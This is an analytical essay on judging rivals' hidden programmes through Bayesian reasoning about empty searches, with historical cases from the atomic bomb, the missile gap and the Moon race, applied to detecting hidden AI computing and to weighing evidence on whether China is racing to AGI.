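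The proof came from the Alsos mission, which the Americans sent into Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. Late in 1944, investigators in Strasbourg examined the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and found that the Germans had made no real progress. According to the history that Stone quotes, the Americans had accepted this conclusion by the summer of 1944 and Alsos reinforced it, but in Stone's own account Groves still resisted it after Strasbourg. Perhaps different Americans changed their minds at different times. The Soviet Union sent a similar mission in 1945, which included Flerov and also found that the German project had not advanced very far.

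The reason Germany had not done so is still in dispute. Stone says that Heisenberg and his colleagues deliberately delayed the work. A letter in The New York Review of Books instead attributes this to poor administration and a technical mistake. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor, so they committed to heavy water, which was scarce. Weart adds that Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured carbon's absorption correctly in 1940, and that the Germans might have changed course if Fermi's colleagues had not persuaded him to keep the figure secret.

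The British were right about German progress without having to settle this dispute. A forecast would have depended heavily on the answer, though, because physicists who have made a mistake may correct it next month, while those who don't want to build a bomb may continue to hold back.

### How much an empty search should count

Missing evidence counts against a programme only as far as the observer would have seen a real one. Let $p$ be the observer's initial probability that a rival has a hidden programme, and $d$ the probability that the search would have found it if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

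$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of $1-d$, on the assumption that the search never reports a programme that isn't there.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden project exists, and a search then finds nothing. If the search had an 80% chance of finding such a project, the analyst's estimate should fall to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall to 0.08/0.98, or about 8%. Two analysts can read the same report of "no evidence" and reach estimates that differ by a factor of nearly four, only because they disagree about how good the search was.

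Large programmes are much easier to detect than small ones, so a search that finds nothing also changes what kind of programme an analyst should expect. Suppose a British analyst gives a 20% probability to a large German project, 40% to a small one and 40% to none, and that the universities' timetables would show gaps 90% of the time for a large project and 10% of the time for a small one. If there are no gaps, the probability of a large project falls to about 3%, but the probability of a small one rises to about 46%. The analyst should become much less worried about a German bomb and slightly more confident that Germany has a modest research effort.

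Flerov's case needs a different calculation, because a secret programme made the gap he noticed more likely. The formula above applies to signs that a programme would produce, such as recruitment or construction. If a programme would remove the signs, their absence is evidence that it exists. An analyst who doesn't decide beforehand which kind of sign is involved can interpret any silence as evidence for or against a programme.

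When the chance of detection is close to zero, an analyst who searches and finds nothing has learned almost nothing about whether a programme exists. The United States was in that position in the early Cold War. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), writes that it had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the first Soviet test of such a weapon in August 1953. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the weapon, dated the Soviet decision to investigate it to June 1948, so American intelligence had missed the project for five years.

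Where evidence was missing, American experts relied on their own assumptions. In January 1950, supporters of an American hydrogen bomb argued successfully that the Soviet Union might well be ahead. Two years later, the American physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller disagreed about how much the Soviets could have learned from Klaus Fuchs, who had passed them early American designs. Bethe thought the designs would have led the Soviets to the same failure the Americans had met, while Teller thought the Soviets might have advanced much further than the Americans.

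Russian archives later supported Bethe on that point, since Soviet scientists worked on one of the unworkable designs until early 1954. But they had also invented a different hydrogen bomb, which they tested in 1953. In 1952 neither man could have settled the argument from the lack of evidence from the Soviet Union.

An observer can learn more from silence by improving the search for evidence. In the late 1940s, American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb varied widely. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pressed for a system that could detect a nuclear explosion from far away, and it was ready just in time to pick up the first Soviet test in August 1949. The Soviet government said nothing about the test until President Truman announced it three weeks later. Once the system was running, a month without signs of a Soviet test was fairly good evidence that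 none had happened, whereas before it had meant very little. It still showed nothing about how soon a test might come.

### Searching for hidden AI computing

A developer that wanted to train advanced AI in secret would need many specialised chips, somewhere to put them and electricity to run them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how well outsiders could find such a facility when enforcing international agreements on AI. They conclude that finding hidden computing is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as dangerous work comes to need less computing.

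The research organisation Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who start from these figures, think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

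Epoch AI has located far fewer chips than it can assign to an owner. The facilities it has identified house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could check from public sources, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. The 15% figure also does not measure the chance of finding a secret data centre, which is probably much higher for a large site and may be lower for a small one.

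The million unaccounted-for chips set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though not a very reassuring one. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If the missing chips were each about that powerful, they could fill ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each. Nobody has shown that any such site exists, and the chips may well be scattered among thousands of ordinary businesses.

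Satellites are the most direct way to look for large data centres, and they need no permission from the country below. They can identify a data centre mainly by the equipment that removes the heat its computers produce. How visible that equipment is depends on the size of the site.

| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Electricity used | Cooling visible from outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
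| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | The whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellite detection of data centres appears reliable above about 10 megawatts and poor below that. The evidence is one open-source project by Joshua Clymer, who tested software that picks out data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

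This is a small test with a bias that is hard to avoid. Researchers can measure a detector's success only on known data centres, most of which nobody tried to hide. However, intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

Applying the rule to these results gives very different answers for large and small sites. Suppose an analyst again starts with a 10% probability for each site, and puts the chance of detection at 95% for an undisguised 10-megawatt site and 10% for a 1-megawatt site. An empty satellite search lowers the probability of the larger site to about 0.6%, but that of the smaller one only to about 9%. A headline saying that satellites had found no secret data centres would therefore be reassuring mainly about large, undisguised sites.

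### Power, purchases and people

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw a large and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mining sites in the United States, some of them using hundreds of megawatts. A 100-kilowatt site doesn't stand out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

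The supply of chips is easier to watch because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its destination. Inspectors searching for hidden computing would then need to find only the chips sold before tracking began. For now, sales records often show who bought chips but not where the chips went.

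Investigators could also notice that a group of well-known researchers had changed employers or dropped out of sight, much as Peierls supposedly looked for missing lecturers. A large project has more staff who might talk, and legal protection for whistleblowers would encourage them to do so. A small site is harder to detect in these ways because it employs few people.

Several weak methods of detection can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellites and informants each have a 50% chance of revealing a secret site if it exists. If their chances are independent, both will miss it only a quarter of the time, and two empty searches lower a 10% estimate that the site exists to about 3%. But if the same thing hides the site from both, such as its small size, the second search adds nothing and the estimate falls only to about 5%.

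A developer trying to hide will look for weaknesses that the detection methods share. It might put its chips inside an existing factory whose cooling and power use already look heavy. A government can also close its airspace to surveillance aircraft and withhold its utilities' records. These methods therefore fail most often against governments, which are the most able to run a large secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They add that the subject needs much more study.

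The estimates will also go out of date. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, better chips fit more computing power into a small building, and new methods let developers spread training across distant sites. A search that would have found any serious project in 2026 might miss one a few years later.

Even after an excellent search, finding no secret site only makes a secret project less likely. It doesn't change the probability that a developer is racing openly, as a company does when it announces an enormous data centre to impress investors. Similarly, if no Chinese AGI project is visible, the government might have a small project, a concealed one or none.

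### What a discovered facility leaves unknown

Suppose an analyst finds a 200-megawatt data centre that its owner has never mentioned. At the ratio in the table, it could house about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The analyst now knows roughly how much computing the owner could do there, but not what the owner does with it. The machines might be training a new frontier model, answering customers' questions with an old one, forecasting the weather or standing half idle while the owner waits for chips.

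Outsiders can't tell what a facility is used for by looking at it from above. Koopmanschap and Barten list ways to learn what a known facility is running, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and repeating a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Nearly all of these require access that the owner can refuse. A refusal is weak evidence of racing, because companies protect trade secrets and armies protect their computers whether or not they are trying to reach AGI first.

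The owner's secrecy about the site should be interpreted in the same way as the missing physics papers. It shows that the owner wanted to hide something from somebody. A firm might be hiding a training run from its competitors, but it might also have bought the chips in breach of export controls, or want to avoid a dispute with neighbours over electricity prices.

Inspectors with full access to a site would learn what it was being used for, and might confirm that it was training the largest model in the world. They would still not know whether rivalry had hurried the project. The construction contracts and the minutes of the meetings that approved them would be better evidence of that.

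## How earlier observers misread their rivals

American observers of the Soviet Union made both kinds of error within about a dozen years. From 1957 to 1961 they raised a false alarm about long-range missiles. After 1969 many came to believe that the Soviet Union had never tried to land people on the Moon, although it had built an enormous rocket to do so. Historians can now check both beliefs against what the Soviet Union was doing.

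### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon able to reach the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a December briefing, moved that date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

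US intelligence agencies thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. According to a footnote in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, they had "arbitrarily defined" 500 as a substantial capability. The figure came from a joint estimate by all the agencies, though modern accounts sometimes blame the Air Force alone. A Foreign Policy article that likens the missile gap to today's AI race attributes the figure to Air Force forecasters, according to a Russian summary by the news site Minval.

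In February 1960, US intelligence agencies approved their first forecast of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares that forecast with the numbers analysts later established.

| Number of launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
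| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Even the low end of the joint forecast for mid-1961, which matched the output of a single missile factory, was 35 times too high. The high end matched the output of two factories.

The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, went furthest in inferring what the Soviet Union meant to build from what it could build. His dissent appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the published conclusions of the February estimate. Walsh noted general agreement that Soviet industry could produce the force he expected by 1962, and he doubted that cost or physical difficulty would stop it. He reasoned that enough ICBMs could give a country "decisive military superiority" and concluded that the Soviet programme was aimed at that, though he had no evidence that anyone in Moscow had ordered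 640 launchers.

Most of the other agencies were more careful. A panel of American missile experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. The agencies therefore stopped describing the Soviet effort as a possible crash programme. They estimated that Soviet leaders would want a force large enough to deter the United States and to strike first if necessary.

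In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, testified that the agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. The change made some senators suspicious, and Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a Senate hearing a week later, wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. The agencies were right to change it, but their forecasts remained far too high because they still had almost no evidence of what Soviet leaders had decided.

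### Boasts, interests and missing launch sites

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the West to overestimate how many missiles his country had. In February 1959, while pressing the West to give way over Berlin, he declared that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. Four months later, CIA analysts who had studied such statements accepted this one as fact. Khrushchev had reason to exaggerate, because a country with few missiles gains more from being thought to have many than a well-armed country does.

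American officials also had interests that may have affected their estimates. The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which would receive much of the money for an American response, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, forecast 200. Their forecast was closer to the truth, but perhaps partly because a smaller threat suited them.

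By April 1960, a US intelligence working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have deployed ICBMs, and had confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the affair for the CIA in 1968, explains in the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) that analysts did not take the lack of firm evidence to mean there were no missiles. This was partly reasonable, because American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country.

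A force of 500 ICBMs would have been hard to miss. Using American contractors' descriptions of what such a programme involved, CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would need up to 500,000 construction workers. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that a programme that large existed, and a 60% chance that the search would find signs of it if it did. When the search found nothing, the analyst should have lowered the 50% to about 29%. Instead, the agencies were further apart in the August 1960 estimate than they had been before.

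New evidence settled the matter within about a year. In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space, and later missions found launch sites under construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. By then analysts also knew that the Soviet Union was testing smaller ICBMs. They concluded that its leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the original missiles, which were huge and could not stay fueled for long.

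In September 1961 the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet ICBM strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The Air Force estimated about 50. One of its reasons, recorded in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was that an aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated "a substantial ICBM capability". This reversed Walsh's earlier argument, which inferred aggressive aims from Soviet capability, so neither conclusion had much independent support.

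The Soviet Union was competing with the United States. It was urgently developing its new ICBMs and already had roughly 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. But American observers were wrong about which weapons it was deploying in large numbers and how soon it would threaten American bases.

### The Moon race that the Soviet Union denied

In July 1963 a leading Soviet scientist told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that Moscow had no Moon programme. A CIA analyst, Sayre Stevens, then reviewed all the available intelligence and found no evidence of one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret at Complex J*. The CIA sensibly judged his report inconclusive. That summer, a satellite photographed new barracks for construction workers at Tyuratam. *The Moon in the crosshairs*, by Day and Siddiqi, identifies the barracks as the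 first sign of the launch site for the N1, a giant rocket.

The scientist's denial may have been true in 1963. Soviet leaders did not formally approve a crewed landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had proposed an American one. *New Secrets of Huge Soviet Moon Rocket Revealed* describes their plan to send two cosmonauts and land one of them. After the approval, anyone who had believed the denial needed to reconsider.

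American analysts took a long time to conclude that the Soviet Union was racing to the Moon, because Soviet construction was slow. In an interview cited in The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 2)*, Stevens recalled that the pace had perplexed the CIA because it seemed too slow to compete. But a country can badly want to be first and still build slowly because it started late or lacks money.

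Better photographs gradually removed the doubt. A CIA briefing for the president, quoted by The Space Review, called the site "an immense project" that was probably connected with a crewed Moon programme. Its launch pads seemed able to handle more thrust than that of the Saturn V, the American Moon rocket. Vick and Day describe a satellite photograph from August 1968 that shows a rocket about 335 feet (102 metres) tall on one of the pads. A rocket that size could have served other purposes, such as launching a space station, but it was much better evidence of a Moon programme than anything Soviet officials said.

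By the end of 1968, senior NASA officials knew from secret reports that the Soviet effort was well behind. *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*, in The Space Review, reports that the intelligence agencies stopped being ambiguous about whether a Soviet landing programme existed in June 1969, a month before the Apollo 11 landing. In early July, a Soviet N1 Moon rocket exploded just after launch. *A taste of Armageddon (part 2)*, by Vick and Day, recounts that the Americans learned of this about a month later, when an analyst saw the wrecked pad on new satellite film.

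After Apollo 11, Soviet officials denied that they had ever meant to land cosmonauts on the Moon, and many people in the West believed them. In 1974 the American newsreader Walter Cronkite told viewers that the Russians had never been in the race. American officials had photographs showing otherwise but, as Readex notes, could not release them without harming national security. Partly because of this secrecy, the public missed a race that the intelligence agencies had seen.

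The Soviet Union's denial that it had raced to the Moon should not have persuaded anyone, since a country that had lost the race had as much reason to deny racing as one that had never entered. Work on a Soviet landing continued after Apollo 11, and American intelligence kept watching it, as The Space Review's *Big Bird and the Big Mother* describes.

Soviet accounts of the lunar programme began to appear openly in 1989, and American engineers visiting Moscow that year saw a surviving lunar lander. Vasily Mishin, who had led the programme, then published his own history of it. For most of the twenty years before 1989, an outsider relying on public sources would have had little evidence against the official denial.

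### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Intelligence services and political leaders tend to judge a rival's intentions from different evidence. Yarhi-Milo showed this in her 2013 article and the book that followed, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014). She studied how the British judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Americans judged the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. The article draws on interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

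The intelligence services relied mainly on counts of weapons and forces, which they were good at measuring. In April 1938, for example, Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. It went to war in September 1939. The chiefs had some idea of what Germany could do from its rearmament, but Hitler was willing to fight before they thought he would be ready.

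Leaders paid more attention to vivid, personal evidence, especially their own meetings with the other side. British prime minister Neville Chamberlain relied partly on Hitler's private assurances. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet intentions had changed. Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish which observers were right, but these two cases suggest that personal impressions can serve one leader well and badly mislead another.

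Even major actions by a rival did not settle arguments about its aims. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was unmoved by Gorbachev's concessions. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not see even the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as a sign of expansionism. An observer who has decided in advance that every concession is a trick, or that every attack is an exception, is in effect giving all new evidence a likelihood ratio of 1, so none of it can change their mind.

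Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American estimates from the later Cold War. Analysts based their forecasts of Soviet forces partly on assumptions about Soviet intentions, then used those forecasts to infer Soviet intentions.

### How the same mistakes recur

Inferring intent from capacity is the easiest of the recurring mistakes to spot, because the analyst usually goes from "could" to "will" without any new evidence. An analyst assessing AI might work out how many chips a country can buy, calculate how large a model it could train with them, and then call that model the country's goal. Even a correct calculation would not show whether anyone has decided to train the model.

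People also assume that a rival thinks as they do. American planners knew that their bomber bases would be most vulnerable in about 1961, before better-protected missiles were ready. They expected Soviet leaders to see this opportunity and hurry to use it, but those leaders chose to wait for a better missile. Comparing a rival with one's own country works better for engineering than for strategy. American experience was a fairly good guide to how many workers a missile base needed but a poor one to how many bases Khrushchev wanted. An analyst who makes this mistake will say what a rival "must" want without citing anything the rival has said or done.

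In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that people tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. The American missile panel of 1959 judged that the first operational Soviet ICBMs would probably be based at Polyarnyy Ural, in northern Russia. The Soviets abandoned construction there that year, for reasons that Parkinson and Potter call obscure. Someone determined to find a plan might see such a false start as deception, but the cause could be a technical problem or a quarrel between departments. The Soviet Moon effort, for example, suffered from rivalry between design bureaus. An assessment of China may be making this mistake if it attributes everything that companies, provinces and ministries do to "Beijing".

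Jervis also discussed how readily people attribute their own hostile acts to circumstances and a rival's to its character. The wording of the February 1960 estimate is a small example. It describes American nuclear weapons as a "retaliatory force" and Soviet ones as being for "strategic attack". Each side may believe that it is only responding while the other sees it as the aggressor.

The same thing happens in AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who wrote in September 2026 that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He thought other companies' models would advance whatever he did. Yet he attributed the danger of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to the company's character, and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. American executives likewise say Chinese competition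 limits how far they can slow down.

An analyst can check for this mistake by swapping the names of the two countries in an assessment and seeing whether its conclusions still seem fair. But the check can't show that both sides are equally defensive. Britain's ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, discounted many of Germany's hostile acts in the 1930s, and a more suspicious reading would have been correct.

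### American beliefs about China's advantages

After Amodei called for pacing, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, examined six popular beliefs that Americans cite as evidence that China is catching up in AI or winning. Three concern inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three outcomes (commercial success, the use of openly released models, and diffusion). In her view, many claims about these advantages mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, or examples for the whole picture.

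Qian's clearest example of a resource mistaken for a capability is electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use for training AI without advanced chips, which China lacks. The forecasters of 1960 made a similar mistake when they worked from factory output. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person, but that matters less to a government deciding whether to build data centres than how much power it can spare.

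On data, she finds that people mistake China's stated ambitions for results. Chinese officials call data a strategic asset, but Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and companies have little incentive to share what they collect. The later stages of training also need specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is still young. Observers who assume a policy has succeeded because Beijing announced it overestimate the degree of central direction.

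Observers can misjudge the movement of AI talent by generalizing from a few examples. Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including the head of the AI company Moonshot. But of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders remember vivid evidence, and the famous returnees are evidence of that kind. The count of 87, however, leaves out researchers who trained in China and never left, and DeepSeek's success is evidence that such people matter.

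Qian thinks that fear of losing leads Americans to seize on evidence that confirms that fear, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. This reasoning is close to the mistake of seeing one's own actions as forced. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, nobody gave her a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, China's actual progress does not determine how fast the United States goes.

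Her analysis is mainly about China's abilities, so it isn't enough to establish what China is trying to do. A country with too few chips may still be racing, as the Soviet Union was when it tried to reach the Moon with a rocket that never worked.

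## The evidence on whether China is racing to AGI

People who say China is racing to AGI and people who say it is not rely largely on the same speeches, plans and budgets. They disagree partly because they treat China as one actor. The central leadership sets national priorities, provincial and city governments compete for investment and approval, and companies have their own ambitions. These actors may have different aims, expect AGI at different times, and respond differently to American progress.

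### The Chinese term for AGI

Much of the argument depends on the meaning of the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". It can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. The first version of ChatGPT was general-purpose, but few people called it AGI.

Whether China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy from 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI depends on the translation of one phrase. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of specialists' comments on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says the plan calls for exploring the development of artificial general intelligence. The writer Johanna Costigan translates the same phrase as "general-purpose AI" and says this is the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI.

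Context sometimes shows what the phrase means. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, first used it in spring 2023. A People's Daily article soon explained it by contrasting it with specialised AI, as the newsletter ChinaTalk noted in an early 2025 piece written as a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general" large models with "industry-specific" ones. "General" there plainly means not tied to one industry, but the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats the meeting as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy.

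The phrase can also mean AGI in the full sense. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, uses it that way, with the English term beside it, in an essay that Tsinghua University published in June 2026. The phrase appears in several of China's strategy documents, but Lu writes that they do not explicitly put forward the concept of AGI. He presumably thinks the phrase means something more modest there, or that a passing mention doesn't count.

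Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He used the English abbreviations, AGI and ASI, in a Chinese sentence. Statements like his are clear about the goal, but an analyst has to check the context each time the Chinese phrase for AGI appears in an official document.

### The central leadership

The Jamestown Foundation makes the fullest case that China's leaders want AGI. Its case starts with the 2017 national AI plan, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, listed mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能 among its research goals. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a key to winning the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to explore its frontiers. In April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he told the Politburo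 that China must "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

These remarks are good evidence that Xi sees AI as a contest between countries, but much weaker evidence that he is seeking AGI. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018 but says his speech presupposed the ambition, and it calls his 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as attainable. A leader who wanted only the best chips and factory robots might have said the same things. If an analyst counts the term as evidence of the ambition when it appears and assumes the ambition when it doesn't, no speech about AI could count as evidence against it.

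Gao Wen, who heads a major state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, made a clearer statement in the People's Daily in February 2025. He wrote that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. His article shows that a scientist with access to the leadership thinks in these terms, though the leadership may not agree.

Published research is harder to fake than a speech. CSET researchers examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most were about routine applications, but that a significant body of work dealt with what they considered precursors to AGI. They concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. The study supports the view that many Chinese scientists are interested in AGI. However, scientists choose some of their own topics, and any country with so many AI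 researchers would produce some work of this kind. The papers also don't show whether these scientists would have worked more slowly without American competitors, and nearly all of them predate ChatGPT.

The evidence against a race is what China's leadership plans and funds. In August 2025 the State Council issued AI Plus, a strategy to spread AI through the economy and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Cowhig (2026), a translator of Chinese official texts, lists its six areas as science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Most of the entries under these areas are uses of AI, such as intelligent cars, medical diagnosis, care for the elderly and disaster response. The science entry is closer to the frontier because it includes automated research and development and large models for research.

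Jamestown argues that diffusion and frontier research support each other, so a diffusion plan is not evidence of indifference to AGI. This is a fair point about the leadership's aim, but it is less convincing about when they expect AGI. A government that thought AGI was two or three years away would have little reason to organise its AI policy around adoption milestones as late as 2035.

The Five-Year Plan supports the same conclusion. According to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, it mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, and refers to "fierce international competition". But the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's tasks, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that the leadership sees AGI as a longer-term goal that researchers should pursue without the country staking its future on it. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial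 general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* likewise contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

Central government spending on AGI also looked small in early 2025. According to ChinaTalk, the government had spent only about $300 million on a much-publicised AI "megaproject", which funded dozens of small studies. An industry ministry programme that named 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") as a priority aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips each, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. The programme also covered the metaverse. ChinaTalk found the sceptical case stronger, especially about the government, but said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and changed their tone in public.

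The new Five-Year Plan contains a possible early sign of such a change. Triolo reports that it calls for national computing hubs and for exploring the construction of "ultra-large" clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the related national computing network as a way to get more out of scarce chips by sending work to underused data centres. That network would share out idle machines, whereas an ultra-large cluster would be a single system that could train a frontier model. If one is built, it will therefore matter who gets to use it.

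The best evidence that the leadership's pace depends on the United States is its reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at cyberattacks. The Chinese government was alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). In August the Chinese company Z.AI said it had done so. Work in China sped up after a rival's advance, which is roughly what we would expect if China were racing. But wanting to match a rival doesn't imply wanting to be first, and a government that feared attacks on its power grid would also want a similar model, to find the weaknesses before attackers did, even if it didn't care who reached AGI.

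Chinese officials take very advanced AI seriously as a danger. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The warning is some evidence against the claim that nobody in the government believes in AGI. It is little evidence of when officials expect AGI, since regulators often list remote risks.

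### Local governments

Local programmes refer to AGI more freely. Beijing's city government helped set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, with support from two national ministries. Its director, the computer vision expert Song-Chun Zhu, has the task of building "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is AGI by almost any definition. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new routes to general AI.

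Other local governments followed. The eastern province of Anhui adopted a three-year plan and helped host a national competition that drew more than 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies if they set up in Anhui. Inner Mongolia held its own contest. In April 2025 Shanghai listed several branches of general AI it wanted to support, including brain-inspired AI and AI for robots.

These programmes are less ambitious than their names suggest. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate observes that the details of local plans emphasise health care, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. Both contests were officially about applying general AI, so a company could do well in them without trying to build anything like a human mind.

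Local officials also have a motive unrelated to the United States. Schaefer says that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets and national performance measures, often without checking whether there was enough demand or electricity. An official in Anhui may want an AGI programme because Shanghai has one. If so, the province is racing other parts of China and would continue at the same speed even if OpenAI shut down.

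It is hard to infer from these programmes when officials expect AGI to arrive. Officials write three-year plans for many things, so a three-year plan for AGI does not necessarily mean they expect it within three years.

National ministries back the institute in Beijing, so it is some evidence of the central government's views. But a government that thinks AGI is distant might still support one research institute as a precaution. Local enthusiasm would be better evidence of a national race if the central government had ordered it or was rewarding provinces for progress towards AGI specifically.

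### The companies

The aims of the leading Chinese developers are much clearer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Wu described it as Alibaba's ultimate goal and suggested that it could create the world's largest industry, since wages make up half of global economic output. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now also called Z.AI), said his company aimed "to lead the world".

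Some of them have since made plans to match their words. Semafor reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to help develop AGI, and that Zhipu would use money from a stock market listing for the same purpose. In July, Tang told employees that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for safety work, including research into how AI systems make decisions.

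Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, took a different view, saying that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Developers who do believe in AGI rarely say when they expect it. Yang's ten years and Tang's two-year project suggest they think important progress is possible fairly soon, but neither timeframe is a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

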